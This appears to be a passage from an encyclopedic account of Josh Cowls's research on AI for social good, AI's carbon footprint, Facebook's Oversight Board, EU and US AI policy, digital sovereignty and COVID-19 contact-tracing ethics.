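The number of projects is also a poor measure of how much good they do. A tool used in a single clinic counts the same as Global Forest Watch, which monitors forests around the world. The evidence of impact could come from a scientific article, but also from a website or a newspaper story. Cowls and his co-authors recognised that many of the benefits were local or at an early stage, and called for closer study of the effects. The database is most useful for showing where people were trying to use AI.

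### Whose good?

Other researchers thought the whole category was misleading. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet made this case in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, an American group that researches AI's effects on society. They described many definitions of AI for social good as "broad, aspirational, and hollow", citing the AI4People report's account of human dignity and flourishing as one example. They argued that such definitions treat society as a single beneficiary, when the same system can help some groups and harm others.

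Their main case was the automation of welfare. Governments present these systems as modern and beneficial to all, but claimants often have to accept more surveillance to receive essential support. Software can easily suspend a payment, and reversing the decision may take the claimant time and money. In India, a man starved to death after a technical problem with the identity card that entitled him to food.

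Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet wanted developers to measure the effects on underserved groups and to design small projects for local conditions in consultation with the people affected. The third clause of the 2021 definition addresses part of their criticism, because a welfare system that worsens inequality would not satisfy that clause. Their criticism applies more strongly to the database, because its test for side effects depended on available evidence, and people who struggle to challenge a welfare decision are also less likely to have their complaints documented.

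In his 2021 introduction to a special issue of *Philosophy & Technology* on AI for social good, Cowls asked whose good these projects serve and who gains a reputation for being good by running them. He observed that a few technology companies already dominated many parts of life, and that several had set up units for socially beneficial AI. Politicians and start-ups also had reasons to exaggerate what AI could do. He still thought that carefully designed systems could help in some areas, but he wanted evidence about the costs and benefits of particular tools.

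Cowls wrote the introduction alone, so it is better evidence of his own views than the joint papers. It is more sceptical than the database paper, though the two are compatible. His questions also apply to the group's research, because the Oxford initiative behind the database had grants from Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The grants connected these companies to work on socially good AI, but do not show that they influenced the results.

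### AI and climate change

Cowls was also the first named author of *The AI gambit*, which credits him and Tsamados with equal contributions. In chess, a gambit is a sacrifice made for a later advantage. Here the sacrifice is the ethical risk and greenhouse gas emissions that come with AI, and the advantage is a better response to climate change. Weighing the two is a more realistic way to judge a project than the third clause of the definition, since it allows some harm if the benefit is large enough.

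The paper divides AI's possible contributions into understanding climate change and responding to it. Researchers had used AI to forecast temperatures, El Niño and wildfires, and to speed up existing climate models. Others had used it to save energy in industry, manage electricity grids and estimate the effects of carbon taxes. Many of these studies were small or took place only on computers. The paper cites a 2018 estimate by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC that environmental uses of AI could cut emissions by 1.5% to 4% by 2030, compared with business as usual. Microsoft had an interest in a high figure because it sells AI.

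Cowls and colleagues considered the ethical risks smaller than those in health or criminal justice, but not negligible. For example, if a city uses AI to place charging stations where people already own electric cars, wealthier districts will get most of the stations, and people elsewhere will have less reason to buy an electric car.

To estimate the carbon cost, they took GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had described in 2020. OpenAI had not published enough detail for an exact figure, so they used a simple calculator:

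emissions = processor time × power per processor × carbon emitted per unit of electricity

Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ calculations, which would have taken one Nvidia V100 chip 355 years at an assumed 28 trillion calculations a second. If Microsoft had done the training in the western United States, it would have emitted about 224 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, as much as 49 typical American cars emit in a year. The published total is consistent with a chip that draws 300 watts on a grid that emits 0.24 kg per kilowatt-hour. The estimate for Amazon's cloud was higher, at 280 tonnes, or 61 cars. Location could make a much larger difference than this, since training a model in South Africa would produce about ten times the emissions of training it in France.

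The estimate covers a single training run. It leaves out the companies' carbon offsets, which might lower it, and all the experiments that came before the final model, which could raise it greatly. It also leaves out the energy the model uses to answer requests. The team concentrated on training because research papers contained more verifiable data about it, but they warned that a widely used product might consume more energy in everyday use than in training. Even the data on training were poor. In a sample of 100 papers from a leading AI conference in 2019, none reported carbon emissions and only one measured energy.

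The paper makes 13 recommendations, ten for European Union policymakers and three for the AI research community. It proposes an observatory to collect evidence on climate projects that use AI, shared climate data of good quality, and money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund for solutions that work. For systems that use personal data or are designed to change behaviour, it recommends ethical audits and a way for people to challenge the systems' aims. To reduce AI's own emissions, the paper recommends that the EU build greener data centres for researchers, develop carbon labels for models, and make research funding conditional on reporting energy use. It also recommends that journals and conferences ask for the same information and reward efficiency as well as accuracy. Cowls also co-wrote a later paper, led by Roberts, on the ethics of using AI to support a circular economy, in which people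 reuse materials instead of throwing them away.

The energy figures in *The AI gambit* are out of date. It cited a forecast by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres' electricity demand could stay almost flat through 2022 if efficiency kept improving. In 2025 that demand grew by 17%, compared with 3% for all electricity, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, put data centres' consumption in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) and projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. These totals include all data centres, but consumption at AI-focused ones rose by 50% in 2025. By November the agency was projecting roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

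The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The 2021 paper's focus on training is therefore a more serious limitation now than it was then.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could also save more than 13 exajoules of energy in 2035, or about 3,600 TWh. That is nearly four times what it projected in April that data centres would use in 2030. But the savings depend on much wider adoption, and energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills.

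## Studies of platforms, governments and contact-tracing apps

Cowls's research agenda, according to his Oxford Internet Institute profile, is democratic decision-making. This includes the question of who may decide, for example who should judge a designer's reasons for departing from the seven factors. His solo chapter *Deciding How to Decide*, in the yearbook he edited with Morley, is about AI's democratic deficit. His joint papers deal with particular cases: who controls what people may post on Facebook, how governments should regulate AI, how far the European Union (EU) can make its own digital choices, and when a state may use people's phones to trace infections.

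### Facebook's "supreme court"

*Constitutional metaphors* (Cowls, Darius and colleagues, 2024) examines how American news outlets came to describe Facebook's Oversight Board as a "supreme court". Cowls was the first author and worked without his regular co-authors, including Floridi, so the paper is better evidence of his own interests than most of his joint work.

The Board reviews decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, about what users may post. According to Rachel Griffin's blog post *Metaphors matter* (Hertie School, 2021), the idea came from Noah Feldman, an American constitutional law professor and friend of Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer. He proposed a "Supreme Court for Facebook" in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, liked the idea and announced the Board later that year. The company wrote the Board's charter and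 bylaws, funded it through a trust, and in May 2020 named the first 20 members, who included a former prime minister and several former judges.

The Board selects cases from users' appeals. According to eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*, the Board's ruling on whether a particular item stays up binds Meta, but its recommendations about the rules do not.

Cowls and his co-authors call the phrase a "constitutional metaphor", meaning one that borrows from ideas such as statehood, democracy or constitutionalism to simplify the question of who governs online platforms. According to Darius's (2023) dissertation, *Are social media platforms accelerators of democratic fragmentation?*, which includes the study, the researchers used Media Cloud, an open-source collection of online news, to count the articles in its US national collection that used the metaphor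 each day from October 2018 to May 2021. They also drew up a chronology of the main events in the coverage. News outlets kept using the phrase long after company officials had stopped, so it no longer depended on the company to promote it.

Cowls and colleagues argue that comparing Meta's Oversight Board to the US Supreme Court hides the Board's true scope and purpose. If Meta deletes a photograph under a badly written rule, the Board can make the company restore the photograph but can only advise it to rewrite the rule. The Supreme Court can strike down a law, a power it established in *Marbury v. Madison*. In early 2021, some commentators were comparing that case with the Board's pending decision on Donald Trump's suspended account. Elected legislatures also make the laws, whereas Meta writes its own policies.

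Their second argument is that people accept a supreme court's authority partly because of its place in a constitution, and that the metaphor transfers some of that acceptance to a body that a private company created. They consider this a threat to responsible platform governance. Griffin had already made a similar case in a Hertie School post, which they cite. She thought the language helped Facebook justify its power over public debate, and proposed describing the Board as corporate self-regulation, which governments can supplement or replace.

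Some of the scholars Griffin criticised had been careful in comparing the Oversight Board to a court. Kate Klonick, who studied the Board's creation, called the comparison "valuable, but also imperfect". Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, used research on why dictators tolerate independent courts to explain why a chief executive with complete control would set up a body that could overrule him. Griffin replied that such warnings get lost in pages of legal analogy, and that plenty of research already explains why companies regulate themselves. The analogy has some basis, though. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with meaningful independence from Meta and with real reforms to the company's content moderation. Tiedeke and Fertmann (2023), in *A Love Triangle?*, shared the worry about court metaphors and studied what the Board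 does instead of arguing about what it is.

The study's claim about harm is its least secure. Darius suggests that constitutional metaphors may reduce trust in democratic institutions and make people more open to conspiracy theories. Counting articles shows how widely a phrase spread, but finding out whether it changed what readers thought of Facebook or of real courts would take a survey or an experiment.

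### The Board since 2021

News outlets were still using the "supreme court" metaphor after the period of the study, including eNCA after the Board's first five years and Tech Brew in *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026). The Board's later history mostly supports the case against the metaphor.

By then the Board had issued more than 200 binding rulings and received over $280 million from Meta, according to Quartz (2026). Meta's platforms have billions of users, so this few rulings can make a large difference only if Meta changes its general practice, which depends on recommendations it is free to refuse. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reported that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta carried out about 75% of the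 recommendations. This is a high rate for advice, although the percentage counts minor clarifications and major reforms equally.

After problems during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop a way of measuring its efforts to protect elections and to share the results. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked. Meta had recently removed an Instagram account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement before the American midterms, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his country's election. The co-chairs regarded both as mistakes that Meta's own safeguards should have caught or passed to expert reviewers.

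Meta can also make much larger changes without the Board's consent. In January 2025 it replaced professional fact-checking with Community Notes, which users write. Tech Brew reports that the new system published only 900 notes in its first six months in the United States, while fact-checkers in the EU labelled roughly 35 million posts over the same period. The figures are not directly comparable, because a single fact-check can put labels on many posts, but the gap is very large. In March 2026 the Board warned that the notes were not a proper substitute for fact-checking and could endanger human rights if Meta introduced them worldwide.

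The Board's future now depends on funding from Meta, the company it oversees. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza announced that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028 with a further payment into its irrevocable trust. MediaPost puts the payment at $13 million. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had cut its contribution sharply in 2026, planned more cuts, and had told Board members that it might pay nothing after 2028. One option was for the trust to set up a new body that would do similar work for other platforms. A Board spokesperson told reporters that nobody had made a decision.

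Governments also fund courts, and often appear before them as a party. But a constitution normally protects a supreme court from a government that would rather spend the money elsewhere, while the trust protects the Board only until its funds run out. The Board is still working for now. In December 2026 it took up a case about Meta's power to disable whole accounts (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). The account had a racial slur in its name and a picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders.

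### Comparing governments' plans for AI

Cowls also co-wrote papers led by Huw Roberts that studied governments rather than companies. In *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (2021), Roberts, Cowls and colleagues compared the AI strategies of the EU and the United States. They examined the kind of society each strategy aimed for, the trade-offs it involved, how closely practice matched the stated aims, and what the differences meant for cooperation.

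They needed a standard that would not simply impose one culture's values on another, so they adopted ethical pluralism, the view that several visions can be valid if each rests on values that people widely regard as desirable, such as democracy, justice, privacy, human rights and care for the environment. They compared these visions to the world's 15 types of electrical plug, which share enough essential features for adapters to work.

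| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | European Commission communication (2018), expert group's ethics guidelines (2019), draft AI Act (2021) | White House reports (2016), American AI Initiative (2019), guidance for federal regulators (2020), National AI Initiative Act (2020) |
| Priority | Citizens' rights | National competitiveness |
| Method at home | Rules that become stricter as the risk increases, with voluntary guidance | Little federal regulation, with public money for research and training |
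| Method abroad | Rules that also bind foreign companies selling in the EU | Open markets for American companies, with export controls against rivals |
| Main weaknesses | Low investment, large differences between member states, no developed position on military AI | Few enforceable protections, different rules from one city or state to another |

Roberts and his co-authors judged the EU's domestic approach ethically superior to the American one, which they considered inadequate because it left companies free to put their own interests first. They did not think the EU's plans were good enough either. Under the draft AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance, and the ban on live biometric surveillance had exceptions for missing children, terrorist threats and serious crime. They also thought the EU had paid too little attention to AI's carbon emissions and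 to harms to society as a whole, such as polarised online debate. AI's benefits were uneven across the EU, with Finland 55 places above Croatia in one ranking of countries' readiness for AI.

The verdict depends partly on the choice of standard. Privacy and human rights were already the EU's declared priorities, while economic growth, the main American aim, was not among the values the authors listed. They openly used their own ethical views to reach a judgement. They also compared a European law that did not yet exist with American policy already in effect. Floridi's membership of the EU expert group is also relevant because the group's guidelines formed part of the European case, although the paper reports complaints that industry had too much influence over the group.

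Parts of the comparison are now out of date. The AI Act became law in 2024, and the final version places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which partly fills one of the gaps the paper identified. In the United States, Cowls and his co-authors saw early signs of firmer federal action under President Joe Biden. Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in 2023, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Cowls and his co-authors had been cautious about deep transatlantic cooperation even under Biden, because the EU wanted to restrain American technology companies and the United States wanted open markets for them.

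An earlier paper had left out China to examine two cases in depth. *Governing artificial intelligence in China and the European Union* (2023) compares the two governments' aims and considers how to promote ethical outcomes. dblp lists Roberts as its first author and Cowls as its second. Cowls also contributed to *The UK reform of data protection* (2022), led by Francesca Mazzi, on the ethical, social and legal implications of changes to British law.

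### European digital sovereignty

*Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) also arose from the conflict over American companies. EU officials had adopted "digital sovereignty" as a goal without agreeing on what it meant, which made it hard to tell whether they were achieving it. The researchers analysed how EU institutions used the term, identified the policies that officials associated with it, assessed how well those policies worked and proposed further measures.

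In their comparison with the United States, the same researchers summarised the usual meaning as the EU's capacity to determine its own long-term social and economic future. American and Chinese technology companies were the main threat to this because they dominated whole sectors of the European economy. The EU responded by regulating outside companies more tightly and supporting European ones.

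They found this agenda incomplete because the EU had not specified whom it wanted to be independent of, or how many of its choices it could make alone. A government can pass a law to control how foreign companies behave, but to stop depending on them it needs its own suppliers of chips, cloud computing and software. The EU had made much more progress with laws than with suppliers. Countries that tried to build their own contact-tracing apps during the pandemic ran into the problem of depending on foreign companies.

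Later research raises doubts about how much the term "digital sovereignty" guided policy. Wenzelburger and König (2024), in *Sending Signals or Building Bridges*, compared speeches by senior Commission officials and members of the European Parliament. Neither group mentioned digital sovereignty often or linked it closely to specific policies, or even to promoting European values abroad. This weakens the link between digital sovereignty and European values in the 2021 paper's title, although speeches are only one place to look for a policy. Lucenti (2026), in *Having Your Digital Cake and Eating It*, describes a more recent and more defensive version of digital sovereignty that calls for EU-based digital industries, more varied supply chains and less reliance on outside powers. That is a clearer answer to the question of independence than Roberts and Cowls had found.

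### When is a contact-tracing app justified?

Governments had little time to settle such questions in the spring of 2020. At least 47 contact-tracing apps were already available when Morley, Cowls and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to judge them in *Ethical guidelines for COVID-19 tracing apps*. The apps warned people who had spent time near someone with the virus, but they could also leave lasting records of users' health, movements and contacts.

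Under the guidelines, which appeared in *Nature*, a government may temporarily restrict some rights to end a pandemic, and refusing to use a necessary app might itself be wrong. But an app must be necessary, proportionate to the danger, scientifically valid and limited in time. These four principles come from European and international human rights law.

Because an app could meet these principles in many ways, the authors added 16 questions. Four of them closely follow the principles and establish whether anyone should build the app at all. The other twelve concern its design and use:

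- **Choice.** People should be free to refuse the app, and to decide which data they share and when.
- **Data.** The data should be anonymous and stay on the user's phone, and users should be able to erase them.
- **Purpose.** Developers should define the app's purpose and keep to it. The app should only help people to prevent infection, and governments should not use it as a pass for returning to work or as grounds for punishment.
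- **Openness and access.** The code should be public, and the app should be free, easy to use and compatible with as many phones as possible.
- **Ending.** There should be a procedure for shutting the app down.

Australia's COVIDSafe app shows how the test works. It did badly on keeping data on the phone because it sent data to a central database, and on access because it did not run on phones with software older than iOS 10 or Android 6.0. The limited choice of phones and worries about who else might see the data kept people from installing it, and more than a month after its release it had not reached the minimum uptake of 40%. Morley and her co-authors concluded that it was becoming irrelevant to managing the pandemic in Australia. They argued that an app that fails is unnecessary and therefore unethical, so the government should improve COVIDSafe or withdraw it.

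This reasoning is a good argument for withdrawing a failed app, but it is a less fair way to judge the decision to launch it, because officials had to decide before they knew how many people would join. It also depends on knowing how many users are enough. The article gives 40% as the minimum for Australia and 60% as the level Singapore needed, without explaining the difference.

Singapore also shows how the requirements can conflict. Its TraceTogether app was voluntary, which kept participation low. Only about 25% of the population had downloaded it, so the government introduced a second system that required people to check in at public places with an identity card or a phone. Morley and her colleagues expected such trade-offs and thought the right balance would depend on a country's laws and values, the spread of the virus and the technology available. For example, an app that excludes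 older phones is easier to justify in South Korea, where more than 95% of people had a smartphone in 2018, than in Japan, where 66% did.

The guidelines call for an independent body, such as a regulator or an ethics advisory board, to assess apps and repeat the assessment at regular intervals, rather than leaving this to designers or governments. Floridi sat on such a board for the British app. An independent board can stop a government from approving its own work, but its members are usually appointed experts, and the guidelines give parliaments and the public no specific role in deciding how much privacy to give up for safety.
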